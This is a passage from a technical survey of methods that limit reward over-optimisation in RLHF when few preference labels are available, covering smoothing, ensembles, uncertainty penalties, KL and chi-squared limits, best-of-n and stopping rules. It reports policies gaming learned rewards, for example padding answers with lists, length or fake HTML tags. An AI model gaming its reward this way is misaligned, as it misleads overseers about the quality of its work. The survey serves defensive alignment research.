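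Iterative data smoothing, the remedy of Zhu and colleagues, changes the labels as well as the model. Each comparison of A with B starts with a label y, which is 1 if the person chose A and 0 if they chose B. Every pass through the data then has three steps:

1. Adjust the reward model to reduce its loss on the current labels.
2. Compute the adjusted model's probability P that the person prefers A.
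3. Replace y with (1 − β) y + β P.

The setting β, between 0 and 1, controls how fast the labels move toward the model's predictions. If β is 0.1, the label y is 1 and the model's prediction P is 0.6, the new label is 0.96.

The outcome depends on whether the reward or the label changes faster. When labellers have compared a pair a thousand times, step 1 quickly brings its reward gap to roughly the right size, before the labels have changed much. When they have compared it only once, the gap hardly changes and the label drifts towards the prediction. A wrong label on a rarely compared pair therefore moves towards what the labels on frequently compared pairs imply.

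Smoothing also keeps the gap finite when no other comparison bears on the pair. Let a be the step size for the gap. Each small step widens the gap by a(y − P) and lowers the label by β(y − P), so the gap grows by a/β for every unit that the label falls. The label starts at 1 and stops when it meets P, which gives

final gap = (a/β) × (1 − P)

The final gap is 0.4, 1.6 and 3.4 for a/β of 1, 10 and 100, respectively. In ordinary fitting, β = 0 and the gap has no limit.

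Few-shot adaptation weakens the main advantage of this method. If every pair has one label, no pair is better tested than another, and smoothing shrinks correct and incorrect gaps alike. Starting from an earlier reward model adds a further risk, because the labels then drift towards that model's predictions. Suppose that model predicts a 20% chance that a new user will choose the shorter of two answers, the user chooses it, and the first pass raises the prediction to 25%. With β = 0.7, the value that Zhu and colleagues used for neural networks, the label falls from 1 to 0.475, so it slightly favours the longer answer, which the user rejected.

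The length of training also matters. Zhu and colleagues prove that the fitted reward gap for a well-tested pair is close to the correct value if training lasts long enough for the reward to move but stops before the labels weaken. In the equations they analyse, the only equilibrium for a pair with conflicting labels is a gap of zero, so training indefinitely would erase the preference.

Their smallest test was the single-seed, 60-label simulation in which their pessimistic method had over-optimised. With smoothing, the loss on the true preferences fell throughout, and heavy optimisation led to the best option. They also fitted reward models with 125 million to 3 billion parameters to a large set of chat comparisons, which a 6-billion-parameter gold model had relabelled. Policies trained against the ordinary reward models over-optimised within a few thousand steps, but with smoothing the gold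 reward kept rising. However, after each pass the researchers restored whichever version of the reward model had so far done best on a large validation set. A developer with 20 labels to spare for validation would measure accuracy with a standard error of about 10 percentage points, which is too imprecise to choose between versions.

### Synthetic comparisons

A developer can create more labels instead of softening the existing ones. Tao, Du and Li (2025) do this in *Limited Preference Data?* without writing any new text. They run each labelled response through a language model and keep the model's last-layer features, known as an embedding. They then train a variational autoencoder, a small network that compresses each embedding to about 16 numbers and reconstructs it. An extra term in the training objective pushes the compressed versions of preferred and rejected responses apart.

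One method creates synthetic responses by adding a little random noise to the compressed embedding of a real response, then expanding the result to full length. It pairs noisy copies of preferred responses with rejected responses, and noisy copies of rejected responses with preferred ones, keeping the original labels. A small reward network then trains on both the real and synthetic pairs.

Tao and colleagues expanded a set of 1,000 comparisons eightfold in several ways. They used each resulting reward model to select the best of 16 responses, then scored the selected responses with a separate gold reward model.

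| Source of the extra comparisons | Chat | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.43 | 0.78 |
| Noise added directly to the embeddings | 1.46 | 0.79 |
| Samples from a normal distribution fitted to the embeddings | 0.94 | 0.43 |
| New text, labelled by a well-trained reward model | 1.73 | 1.11 |
| Noise added through the autoencoder | 2.20 | 1.48 |

In the third row, badly made synthetic data was worse than none. The last row is surprising because the text-based method could learn from another reward model's judgements, while the autoencoder had no new information about anyone's preferences. The autoencoder's benefit must come from smoothing the reward function around the responses people had already judged.

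The method assumes that small changes to a response do not reverse a preference. Tao and colleagues prove that the true reward gap between two synthetic responses is at least the original gap, minus one term that grows with the noise and another that grows with the autoencoder's reconstruction error. If the two original responses had nearly equal rewards, this bound does not guarantee that the synthetic responses keep the same order. The method also assumes that the original label is right, since every synthetic pair made from the original inherits its label.

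Expanding a set of 100 comparisons fourfold with noisy copies raised the gold score from 0.68 to 0.93. This is encouraging for small datasets, but the reward network was trained from scratch, and best-of-16 is only light optimisation. The copies stay close to the labelled responses, so they offer little protection against behaviour that a policy discovers far from those responses.

### Scoring with several reward models

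An ensemble gives each response several scores, r₁ to r_k, which the developer has to combine into one reward. Researchers have mostly used these rules:

| Rule | Combined reward |
|---|---|
| Mean | Average of r₁ to r_k |
| Worst case | Lowest of r₁ to r_k |
| Penalised mean | Average − λ × spread of r₁ to r_k |

The spread can be the standard deviation or the variance, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The worst-case and penalised rules are forms of pessimism. Suppose four reward models score three responses, of which C is bad:

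| Response | Four scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean − standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0, 2.2, 1.9, 2.1 | 2.05 | 1.9 | 1.94 |
| B | 5.0, 0.5, 4.5, 1.0 | 2.75 | 0.5 | 0.73 |
| C | 4.0, 4.1, 3.9, 4.2 | 4.05 | 3.9 | 3.94 |

The mean ranks B above A because two of the models score B very highly. Both cautious rules rank A above B, which prevents the policy from exploiting the two high scores for B if they are errors, but gives the user a worse answer if the two low scores are the errors. Every rule ranks C first. All four models make the same error on C, so their scores for it vary no more than their scores for A.

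The cautious rules need scores on a common scale. Since the zero of a learned reward is arbitrary, one model could give the lowest score to everything because its zero is lower. Eisenstein and colleagues prevent this by adding a small multiple of (r(A) + r(B))² to the loss for each labelled pair, which pulls every model's scores towards the same centre. If the penalty uses the variance, the right λ also depends on the scale of the rewards, because doubling all the rewards doubles the mean but quadruples the penalty.

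### The first ensemble tests, 2022 to 2023

In an early attempt in 2022, Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving used ensembles of reward models to choose which comparisons to label. According to Eisenstein and colleagues, Gleave and Irving reported negative results and suspected that the ensemble members were too alike because they all came from one pretrained language model.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) reported much better results, using ensembles to limit over-optimisation. A 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled a pair of responses for each of 46,000 prompts. In a second version of the data, the researchers made 25% of the labels wrong, roughly the rate at which human labellers disagree. They fitted five reward models, usually with 44 million parameters each, to the same labels, varying only the starting weights of the final layer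 and the order of the data.

In best-of-n selection with up to 12,500 responses, all three rules improved the final gold reward over the average single model, by up to about 30% with correct labels and 75% with noisy ones. The mean still over-optimised when the labels were noisy, but the worst-case and variance-penalised rules did not. In reinforcement learning, these two rules reduced over-optimisation without eliminating it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 prevented it, whereas a single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2 and ended with a lower gold reward.

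Coste and colleagues also tracked how much the five reward models disagreed during reinforcement learning with noisy labels. When the policy trained on the models' mean score, the variance of their scores grew to about two and a half times its starting value. With the variance penalty, it grew by only about 20%. The policy had evidently been moving towards responses on which the models disagreed, and the penalty discouraged this.

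Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion later that year with their T5 reward models and human labels. They compared ensembles of five models that shared one pretraining run with ensembles of five from separate runs. In best-of-n selection of summaries, a larger reward model preferred the selected summary to the reference policy's 85.3% of the time when a single reward model made the selection, 87.3% when an ensemble with shared pretraining did, and 90% when an ensemble with separate pretraining did. The rule for combining the ensemble's scores made little difference, and the plain mean was usually the best or close to it.

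Even separate pretraining did not prevent exploitation in reinforcement learning. Lists appeared in about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected chat answers in the labelled data, but in about half of the policy's answers after training against the ensemble. Summaries doubled in length, as did the longest passage copied from the post. When the researchers trained the policy for factual consistency instead, it wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, which left less room for factual errors. All the members of each ensemble rewarded these changes, as the four models reward response C.

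Disagreement between reward models doesn't always reveal such errors, because the models often extrapolate in the same direction. Suppose four models learn from short answers to add 0.010, 0.011, 0.009 and 0.010 to the reward for each word. They give a 1,000-word answer rewards of 10, 11, 9 and 10, with a standard deviation of 0.7. As answers get longer, the mean reward grows about fourteen times as fast as the standard deviation, so a longer answer still gets a higher penalised reward unless λ is above about 14.

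The later paper *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves a precise form of this limit, assuming that each ensemble member's reward is an independent draw from a distribution of possible fits. As the ensemble grows, the true reward of a policy trained on the ensemble mean approaches that of a policy trained on the average of the whole distribution. The gap shrinks like 1/√n for n members. If the distribution's average equals the true reward, the error disappears as the ensemble grows, but if all fits share a bias, the ensemble converges to the policy that is best for the biased reward. For example, if each score has a shared error of 2 and an independent error with a standard deviation of 1, averaging a hundred models reduces that standard deviation to 0.1 but leaves the shared error at 2. The paper does not test ensembles experimentally,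 and in the worst case the constant in its bound grows exponentially as the KL penalty weakens.

### Uncertainty from one reward model

Running five large reward models is expensive, so later research has mostly tried to measure uncertainty with one. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, use the features φ in the model's last layer. When the features are unrelated to each other, their formula for the uncertainty of a new response reduces to

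U = b √( Σ φⱼ² / Mⱼ )

Here b is a constant and Mⱼ is a small constant plus the sum of feature j's squares over all the labelled responses. Suppose the small constant is 1 and there are 50 comparisons, or 100 responses. A new response that has only one feature gets U = 0.1b if that feature equals 1 in all 100 labelled responses, and U = b if it equals 0 in all of them. Unlike an ensemble's disagreement, U is high for a response with unfamiliar features even if every model in the ensemble would give it the same score.

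The formula counts responses rather than the differences between them, which is a weakness when there are few labels. The feature that equals 1 in all 100 responses cancels out of every comparison, so the labels give no information about its weight, yet the formula assigns it low uncertainty. In adaptation, the developer must also decide whose data to include in Mⱼ. If Mⱼ includes only a new user's 20 comparisons, U is high for almost every response. If it also includes earlier users' data, U can be low for responses whose value to the new user is unknown.

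Zhang and colleagues then train the policy against the least favourable plausible weights for the reward model's final layer. They choose these weights for the policy's responses as a whole, measured relative to acceptable reference responses. This is less pessimistic than penalising each response separately. The theory behind U assumes an infinitely wide network. The experiments used large public datasets of chat and summary comparisons.

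The Bayesian non-negative reward model, from February 2026, builds uncertainty into the fit itself. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, write the reward as

r = Σ θₖ wₖ, with every θₖ and wₖ at least 0

θₖ is how strongly the response shows factor k, and wₖ is the factor's weight, which is the same for all responses. The method estimates a probability distribution for each of these numbers, starting from a prior that favours values near zero. The loss includes a penalty for moving away from the prior, so a factor gains a large weight only if the labels support it strongly enough. The aim is to keep weak coincidences, such as preferred answers being slightly longer, out of the reward.

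With 40,000 comparisons and a 2-billion-parameter language model, the method raised accuracy on held-out comparisons to 74.2%, from 68.8% with ordinary fitting. An ensemble reached 69.9%. On a test set whose rejected answers were deliberately longer and better formatted, the method reduced the correlation between length and reward from 0.49 to 0.12. On one benchmark, a model fitted with the method to 1,000 comparisons was as accurate as an ordinary one fitted to 20,000.

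That low-data test measured only prediction accuracy. For reinforcement learning, Duan and colleagues used a much larger reward model that had already learned from extensive preference data. GPT-4.1 preferred the trained policy's answers 50% of the time and the original policy's 22% of the time, with ties in the rest. Two human experts judged 50 pairs and preferred the trained policy's answers 51% of the time and the original policy's 31%. These results show that training helped, but comparing the trained policy with one trained on an ordinary reward model would have tested the Bayesian part better. For few-shot use, the prior would probably also need to change, because it pulls weights towards zero, while a developer adapting an existing reward model would want to pull them towards that model's weights.

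### Whether the reward's sign can be trusted

Many reinforcement-learning methods for language models sample a group of answers to each prompt and compute each answer's advantage A, its learned reward minus the group's average. Training makes an answer more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative, so an error that flips the sign pushes the policy the wrong way. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, published in April 2026, ask how far the reward model's final-layer weights would have to move to flip it. The answer is

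Δ = |A| / (distance between the answer's features and the group's average features)

Ono and colleagues multiply the advantage by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε is the size of error they want to guard against. Suppose ε is 0.2 and two answers each have an advantage of 0.5. If the first answer's features are at distance 1 from the group average, Δ is 0.5 and the adjusted advantage is 0.3. If the second answer's are at distance 5, Δ is 0.1 and the adjusted advantage is −0.5, so training now makes that answer less likely. The more unusual an answer is, the larger a positive advantage must be to stay positive. The rule also changes the advantage of an equally unusual answer from −0.5 to +0.5, so training makes that answer more likely. Ono and colleagues set ε so that the advantage changes sign for a chosen share of the answers in each batch, which was 40% in one experiment.

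The calculation requires only the current answers and the reward model's last layer, so a developer can apply it to an adapted reward model without access to the earlier comparisons. Ono and colleagues compared it with several alternatives, including behaviour-supported policy optimisation, a 2025 method that changes how the reward model is fitted. The figures are the percentage of prompts on which a gold reward model preferred the policy's response to a human-written one.

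| Method | Summaries, 1B policy | Summaries, 1.5B policy | Instructions, 1.5B policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 15.7 | 27.3 | 37.8 |
| Unmodified reinforcement learning | 21.0 | 66.9 | 26.9 |
| Ensemble with variance penalty | 6.1 | 59.6 | 38.3 |
| Behaviour-supported optimisation | 40.4 | 78.3 | 31.3 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 47.0 | 58.1 | 36.0 |
| Ono and colleagues | 60.0 | 66.0 | 48.6 |

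On the instruction task, unmodified training left the policy worse than before, and only the new method clearly improved it. On summaries with the 1.5-billion-parameter policy, behaviour-supported optimisation was clearly the best method, and the new method did no better than unmodified training. The ensemble's poor results on summaries seem to contradict those of Coste and colleagues, but this ensemble had only three members, each smaller than the single reward model so that the total size was similar.

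The researchers used the gold model to choose every method's settings, which a developer with only a learned reward cannot do. The method also fails to detect some shared errors. If every answer in a group ends with the same flattering note, the note adds equally to each answer's features and to the group average, so it has no effect on Δ.

### The smallest label sets

None of these studies tested its method by adapting an existing reward model with a few dozen comparisons.

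| Method | Fewest labels reported | What the researchers measured at that size |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative data smoothing | 60 | True reward of an optimised policy, in a simulation with 10 or 20 options |
| Synthetic comparisons | 100 | Gold reward after best-of-16 |
| Bayesian non-negative model | 1,000 | Prediction accuracy |
| Ensembles, Eisenstein and colleagues | About 22,000 | Best-of-n and reinforcement learning |
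| Ensembles, Coste and colleagues | 46,000 in the main experiments | Best-of-n and reinforcement learning |
| Advantage-sign robustness | 116,000 | Reinforcement learning |

Ono and colleagues found that their method's advantage over unmodified training was largest with 116,000 labels and shrank as they added more. Duan and colleagues saw a similar pattern in accuracy between 1,000 and 20,000 labels. Extending either trend down to 50 labels would be risky, because the reward model may then be wrong too often for any measure of its uncertainty to be reliable.

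The ten-label test of OPRIDE's discount rule comes closest to testing pessimism with few labels, but it did not involve adapting an earlier reward model.

### When agreement comes from the prior

Reward models can also agree because they were adapted from the same earlier model. Suppose a developer adapts one reward model four times to the same 20 comparisons. If the labels change only a few mixing weights, and each run starts from the same values and uses all the labels at every step, the four adapted models are identical. Their disagreement is therefore zero for every response, however little the labels establish. Low-rank adaptation with different random seeds produces some variation, but the four models still share the earlier model's scoring tendencies on anything the 20 comparisons don't cover. All four may have given response C a score of about 4 simply because earlier users liked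 answers of that kind.

Resampling the labels is an easy way to make the models differ. For each model, the developer draws 20 comparisons at random from the 20 available, allowing repeats, so each model misses about a third of them. The models will then disagree on rankings that depend on one or two labels, but they will share any errors in the prior because they all start from it. To expose those errors, the developer would need different starting points, such as reward models fitted to separate groups of earlier users or built on separately pretrained language models.

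The developer can also score each response with the reward model as it was before adaptation. If C already scored 4.0 and none of the 20 comparisons involved anything like it, the models' agreement about C reflects the prior and is not evidence about the new user. Asking the user is then more informative than fitting a fifth model. The four models score C higher than A by 2 on average, which implies an 88% chance that the user will choose C. Under the models, there is only about a 1.4% chance that the user will choose A and then also choose the lower-scored response in a second pair of this kind.

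## Limiting how far the policy is optimised

Even careful fitting leaves errors that no measure of uncertainty detects, such as those that every adapted model inherits from the original model. Limiting optimisation reduces the harm from these errors even if nobody has found them, because the policy can't move far towards behaviour that the reward model overrates. The limit also means the policy improves less where the reward model is right.

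### The KL penalty

Lambert describes a penalty on KL divergence from the reference policy as still the most popular limit for language models in 2026. Training then maximises

average learned reward − β × KL divergence

According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), developers usually subtract β × [log π(token) − log π_ref(token)] from the reward for each token (a word or part of a word) that the policy writes, and add the reward model's score at the end of the response.

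The best policy for this objective has a simple form. Define

π_β(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Rearranging gives r(y) = β log π_β(y) − β log π_ref(y) + β log Z. With this substituted for r, the objective becomes

β log Z − β × (KL divergence of π from π_β)

The first term is the same for every policy and a divergence is never negative, so the maximum is at π = π_β. This policy is the exponential weighting from the three-option example, with λ = 1/β. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the optimised policy can therefore never use a response to which the reference policy gives zero probability, however high the response's score.

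The coefficient β is the penalty, in points of learned reward, for each nat of KL divergence. It also determines how strongly a gap between two scores changes the policy. If response A scores 1 point more than B, the best policy multiplies the odds of A against B by exp(1/β), which is 2.7 for β = 1, 7.4 for β = 0.5 and about 22,000 for β = 0.1. Choosing β without seeing the true reward therefore means guessing how large the reward model's errors are. A developer who thinks a one-point gap could easily be a mistake should not choose β = 0.1.

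The right β also depends on the scale of the rewards, since doubling every learned reward has the same effect as halving β. A reward model refitted to a few labels can change scale from one fit to the next. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, mention that it is common to choose a target divergence and adjust β during training to stay near it, instead of fixing β.

### Whether the penalty does more than early stopping

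Gao and colleagues varied the penalty while keeping the policy and the reward model at 1.2 billion parameters each. A stronger penalty made the gold reward level off earlier, but did not change the gold reward reached at a given divergence. It raised the learned reward at that divergence, so it only widened the gap between the two rewards. They concluded that the penalty affected the gold reward in a similar way to early stopping. If that holds generally, a developer can save copies of the policy during one unpenalised run and choose among them, instead of repeating the run for each β.

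Gao and colleagues warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to the training settings. They used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which also discourages large moves away from a recent version of the policy, so the policy was somewhat constrained even in their runs with β = 0.

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) found a clearer benefit in a later study, *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained Qwen 2.5 policies to follow instructions, using preferences from GPT-4.1 Nano. They tuned the strength of each method and stopped runs early based on the win rate on training prompts. GPT-4.1 Nano then compared the policies' answers with reference answers.

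| Method | Win rate, 0.5B policy | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| KL penalty with reference resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularisation | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

The policies trained without a KL penalty did 4 to 9 points worse than those trained with one, even though they had early stopping. This is good evidence that the penalty can do more than choose a stopping point, although the study repeated the full pipeline only for the 1.5-billion-parameter policy and, unlike Gao and colleagues, did not compare policies at equal divergence.

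The benefit of a penalty seems to depend on how easily a policy can exploit the reward. Ackermann and colleagues also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on school mathematics problems. With a program checking the answers, accuracy was 72.9% without a penalty and 72.4% with one. With a small language model as the judge, accuracy fell from 37.5% before training to 1.9% without a penalty, but rose to 55.5% with one. Without the penalty, the policy learned to fill its answers with excessive brackets and invented HTML tags, which the language model wrongly rewarded. A reward fitted to a few dozen comparisons is probably closer to the small language model than to the program in how easily it can be exploited.

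The last two methods in the table loosen the tie to the original policy. With reference resets, the developer periodically replaces the reference policy in the penalty with the current policy. In theory, i rounds allow as much total movement as a single round with a penalty weight of β/i, so resets do not enforce a fixed limit. Gradient regularisation drops the KL penalty and subtracts a multiple of the gradient's squared length from the objective. This steers training away from sharp peaks, where a small change in the policy greatly changes the learned reward. Ackermann and colleagues argue that such peaks are often errors in the learned reward, because true quality rarely changes so abruptly.

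Gradient regularisation outperformed the KL penalty by the most when the reward model was least accurate, which makes it promising for few-shot use. However, it does not protect against a broad error, such as a high score for every answer in a certain style. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that it could favour flat regions where the reward is wrong.

None of these methods corrects the reward model. For this reason, *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the KL penalty a "last-resort hedge" and recommends improving the reward first, but a developer with few labels may have no way to improve it further.

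### When a small divergence allows a large error

A KL limit restricts how often the policy can do unusual things, but it doesn't limit how much the reward model overrates them. Kwa and colleagues show that this matters when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error larger than t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows.

Suppose the reward model overrates some responses by t points, and the policy learns to give them with probability 1/t. This adds about 1 point to the average learned reward, whatever t is. The table shows the divergence from the reference policy that this requires if the reference policy gives such responses with probability 1/t² (a heavy tail) or exp(−t) (a light tail).

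| Size of error (t) | How often the policy exploits it | KL, heavy tail (nats) | KL, light tail (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 10 | 0.14 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 1 in 100 | 0.036 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.006 | 0.99 |

If errors in the learned reward are heavy-tailed, a policy can exploit large errors while diverging little from the reference policy. Kwa and colleagues prove that some policies then reach an arbitrarily high learned reward with almost no divergence, but have a true reward no better than the reference policy's. They call this catastrophic Goodhart. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward is also light-tailed and has no upper bound, weakening the penalty can raise the true reward indefinitely.

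They then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The scores of 16,000 texts written by a chat model looked approximately normal, and so did the smaller model's scores for random tokens. The larger model's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. A direct search for high-scoring text also found little to exploit. Using the search's best text in 1% of answers would increase the KL divergence by about 13 nats and the average learned reward by only 0.02.

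These tests are reassuring about ordinary reward models, but they measured the tails of the rewards, not of the errors. Kwa and colleagues think errors in practice are probably not independent of the true reward. Neither reward model was adapted with only a few labels. In that setting, fitting a single comparison to convergence can create an enormous gap between the rewards of the two responses. The theory shows only that catastrophic policies exist, and training may not find them.

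### Penalties that depend on coverage

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL penalty is too weak because it allows exponential changes in probability. If rewards lie between 0 and 5 and β is 0.5, a KL penalty can make a response up to exp(10), or about 22,000, times as likely. They propose the chi-squared divergence, which equals (C − 1)/2, where C is the coverage coefficient. With the same rewards and β, this penalty can make a response at most about 11 times as likely.

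The chi-squared penalty is useful because the reward model overstates the reward by at most √(C × ε²), and the penalty acts directly on C. In the three-option example, the true reward peaks at 0.91 under the chi-squared penalty and at 0.49 under the KL penalty.

The two penalties can give similar guarantees if the errors are light-tailed. Jain and colleagues prove that the KL-penalised policy reaches the best possible worst-case rate when the errors are normally distributed, which is one such case. Huang, Zhan and colleagues do not assume normal errors, and without that assumption the KL-penalised policy can fall short of that rate for every β. The dispute over the KL penalty is therefore partly about what errors to expect, and a small set of labels can't settle that.

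### Best-of-n as a limit

Best-of-n has a built-in limit, because no response can become more than n times as likely as it was under the reference policy, however much the scores differ. By the usual formula, its KL divergence from the reference policy is 0.64 nats for n = 4, 1.84 for n = 16 and 3.17 for n = 64.

A larger n gives a better chance of drawing a good response, but also a better chance of drawing an overrated one. Huang and colleagues, in their 2025 study of best-of-n, prove that its shortfall from a better policy is at most a constant times

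R × C × log(R/ε) / n + √(n × ε²)

Here R is the largest possible reward, ε² is the reward model's average squared error, and C measures how well the reference policy covers the better policy. The guarantee requires n to be at least a constant times C × log(R/ε). As n grows, the first term shrinks and the second increases, and their sum is smallest when n is proportional to (R × C × log(R/ε) / ε)^(2/3). If ε doubles, the best n falls by a factor of about 1.6, ignoring the logarithm.

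Several methods from 2025 and 2026 soften the selection so that drawing more responses does not automatically mean optimising harder:

- Soft best-of-n picks each response with probability proportional to exp(r/β). As n grows, it approaches the KL-penalised policy. Jain and colleagues get the same effect by adding random noise to the scores and picking the highest. The average error of the selected response then approaches a finite limit, while under ordinary best-of-n it keeps growing.
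- Best-of-Poisson, from *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), draws a random number of responses and keeps the best. It closely matches the KL-penalised policy if the rewards are uniformly distributed.
- InferenceTimePessimism, from Huang and colleagues, applies the chi-squared penalty. It uses a sample of responses to set a threshold, then accepts new responses with probability proportional to how far their scores exceed it.

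Suppose four responses score 1, 2, 3 and 6. Best-of-4 always returns the one that scores 6. With β = 2, soft best-of-n picks it 69% of the time, and sampling with the chi-squared weights picks it 63% of the time.

Huang and colleagues compared InferenceTimePessimism with best-of-8,192 on school mathematics problems. With the weakest of four reward models, best-of-8,192 lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to the reference policy, while InferenceTimePessimism raised it by 0.9%. With the strongest, best-of-8,192 raised accuracy by 13.1% and InferenceTimePessimism by 12.4%, so InferenceTimePessimism had no advantage. They reported results for the best β, which a developer can't identify without some measure of the true reward.

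### Capping and reshaping the reward

A developer can also cap the reward. If the capped rewards span a range of B points, training with a KL penalty of weight β can make a response at most exp(B/β) times as likely as it was under the reference policy. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart.

The cap has to be close to the true reward for good behaviour. In the three-option example, capping the learned reward at 1 makes the overrated option tie with the best one. Heavy optimisation then gives a true reward of 0.97, because the reference policy chooses the best option 30 times as often as the overrated one. A cap of 2 only delays the failure. A reasonable cap is the highest learned reward among responses that the person preferred, though this removes any incentive to improve beyond them.

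A smoother alternative replaces the score with the predicted probability of beating an ordinary response, 1 / (1 + exp(−(r − r₀))), where r₀ is the ordinary response's reward. Raising a response's lead over r₀ from 1 point to 2 then adds 0.15 to the probability, while raising it from 5 to 6 adds only 0.004. This weakens the incentive to seek extreme scores in reinforcement learning. It has no effect on best-of-n, because the order of the responses stays the same.

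The bound on the policy's divergence should apply to each response, not to the average. Kwa and colleagues show that if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, bounding only the average can let the policy get nearly all the available reward from a few extreme errors. The policy then has more to gain from reducing its divergence than from improving its other answers.

### When to stop

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) derive a stopping rule that needs no reference policy. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, so its average reward is a weighted sum of those frequencies. The learned and true rewards are then two directions in the same space, separated by an angle θ.

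If the next training step makes an angle φ with the learned reward, and the true reward lies a further θ away, then the step makes an angle of φ + θ with the true reward. The true reward falls if this angle exceeds 90 degrees. Training should therefore stop when the gain in learned reward per unit of policy change drops below sin θ times its largest possible value. If θ is 30 degrees, the threshold is half the largest possible value.

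In small simulated environments such as grid worlds, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. The stopping rule prevented the fall in every case, but gave up 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The guarantee also requires an upper limit on the angle θ. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from expert judgements, but fifty labels would give only a rough estimate, and the guarantee fails if the estimate is too low.

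Fresh labels can also be used to set the limit directly. In *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026) draw several responses to each of a small number of prompts and obtain a trusted score for each response. They then choose the weights on the reward model and the reference policy that would have produced the highest average trusted score. The reward model's weight can become negative if it tends to score worse responses higher. Ten prompts with four responses each would require 40 ratings, which may be as many labels as the adaptation itself used.

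If the person gives comparisons instead of scores, the developer could save the policy at intervals and ask them to compare each version with the previous one. Suppose training continues only if the new version wins at least 11 of 20 comparisons. This rule would wrongly stop training 24% of the time if the new version's true win rate were 60%, and wrongly continue 13% of the time if it were 40%. The check is useful, but several rounds would use most of a small labelling budget.

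### Limits for robots

A robot policy trained from scratch starts out acting almost at random, so keeping it close to its starting behaviour has little value. If the reference policy chooses uniformly among k actions, the trained policy's KL divergence from it is log k minus the trained policy's entropy, a measure of randomness. Penalising this divergence only encourages random behaviour, which can still take the robot far outside the labelled examples.

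Demonstrations or recorded attempts provide a better anchor, as in Lee and colleagues' experiments and OPRIDE. The anchor has to cover situations as well as actions, because small changes at each step can add up to a very different trajectory. Laidlaw and colleagues, cited by Kwa and colleagues, found that a KL penalty on actions can be ineffective and proposed penalising changes in the situations the robot visits. Such a penalty can also fail, as Tien and colleagues' classifier did.

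If the robot already has a reliable task reward, the developer can keep it in the sum and add the new preference reward with a weight w:

total reward = task reward + w × preference reward

If the preference reward for a whole attempt lies between 0 and B, the policy that maximises the total reward loses at most w × B of the task reward. Otherwise the policy that maximises the task reward alone would have a higher total. For example, if closing a drawer earns 10, B is 1 and w is 2, optimising for style can reduce the success rate by at most 20 percentage points. This limit holds only if the task reward is right and training finds the best policy, but the preference reward does not have to be accurate.

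Hard constraints apply whatever the learned reward is. A controller can cap joint speed and contact force, or keep the arm out of certain areas. A speed cap just above that of the fastest labelled attempt would have stopped the Reacher arm from spinning, and a forbidden area behind the person's head would have blocked the worst behaviour in Feeding. Such constraints prevent specific harms, but someone has to think of them, and a robot that meets them all may still fail at its task.

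### Tightening the limit as labels become fewer

Theory supports limiting optimisation more tightly when there are fewer labels. The table shows how each setting changes if the number of comparisons falls from 5,000 to 50. The first row follows from Huang, Zhan and colleagues' rule that β should be proportional to 1/√m for m comparisons. The next two rows are based on the assumption that the reward model's squared error is proportional to 1/m, and the last is based on Aouad and colleagues' result that divergence beyond about log m brings no further gain.

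| Setting | Change from 5,000 labels to 50 |
|---|---|
| β for the chi-squared penalty | 10 times larger |
| β for soft best-of-n, with normal errors | 10 times larger |
| n for best-of-n, ignoring the logarithm | 4.6 times smaller |
| Largest useful KL divergence, apart from an unknown constant | From 8.5 to 3.9 nats |

These results agree on the direction but not the amount. If the learned rewards are normally distributed, increasing β tenfold reduces the divergence of the KL-penalised policy by a factor of 100. Reducing n by a factor of 4.6, from 64 to 14, only lowers the divergence from 3.2 nats to 1.7. The rules come from different worst cases and leave out constants that a developer can't measure. Huang, Zhan and colleagues say it is unclear how to choose the best β from data.

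When a reward model is adapted, relevant comparisons from earlier tasks or users reduce its error, so 50 new labels may be as useful as several hundred without adaptation. But if the earlier reward model has a bias that the new labels do not correct, part of the error stays the same however many labels the developer collects. The limit on optimisation should then stop loosening as labels are added, even though the formulas would let it loosen further.

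In the study that used real users' comparisons to select from 20 answers or 40 images, less than 3 nats of optimisation gave useful results. On that evidence, best-of-16 is a reasonable starting point if the reference policy's ordinary answers are acceptable. A target of about 2 nats is probably cautious for reinforcement learning, which needs more divergence than best-of-n to over-optimise. The developer can raise the target as long as fresh comparisons still favour the new policy.

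## Checking whether the policy has exploited the reward

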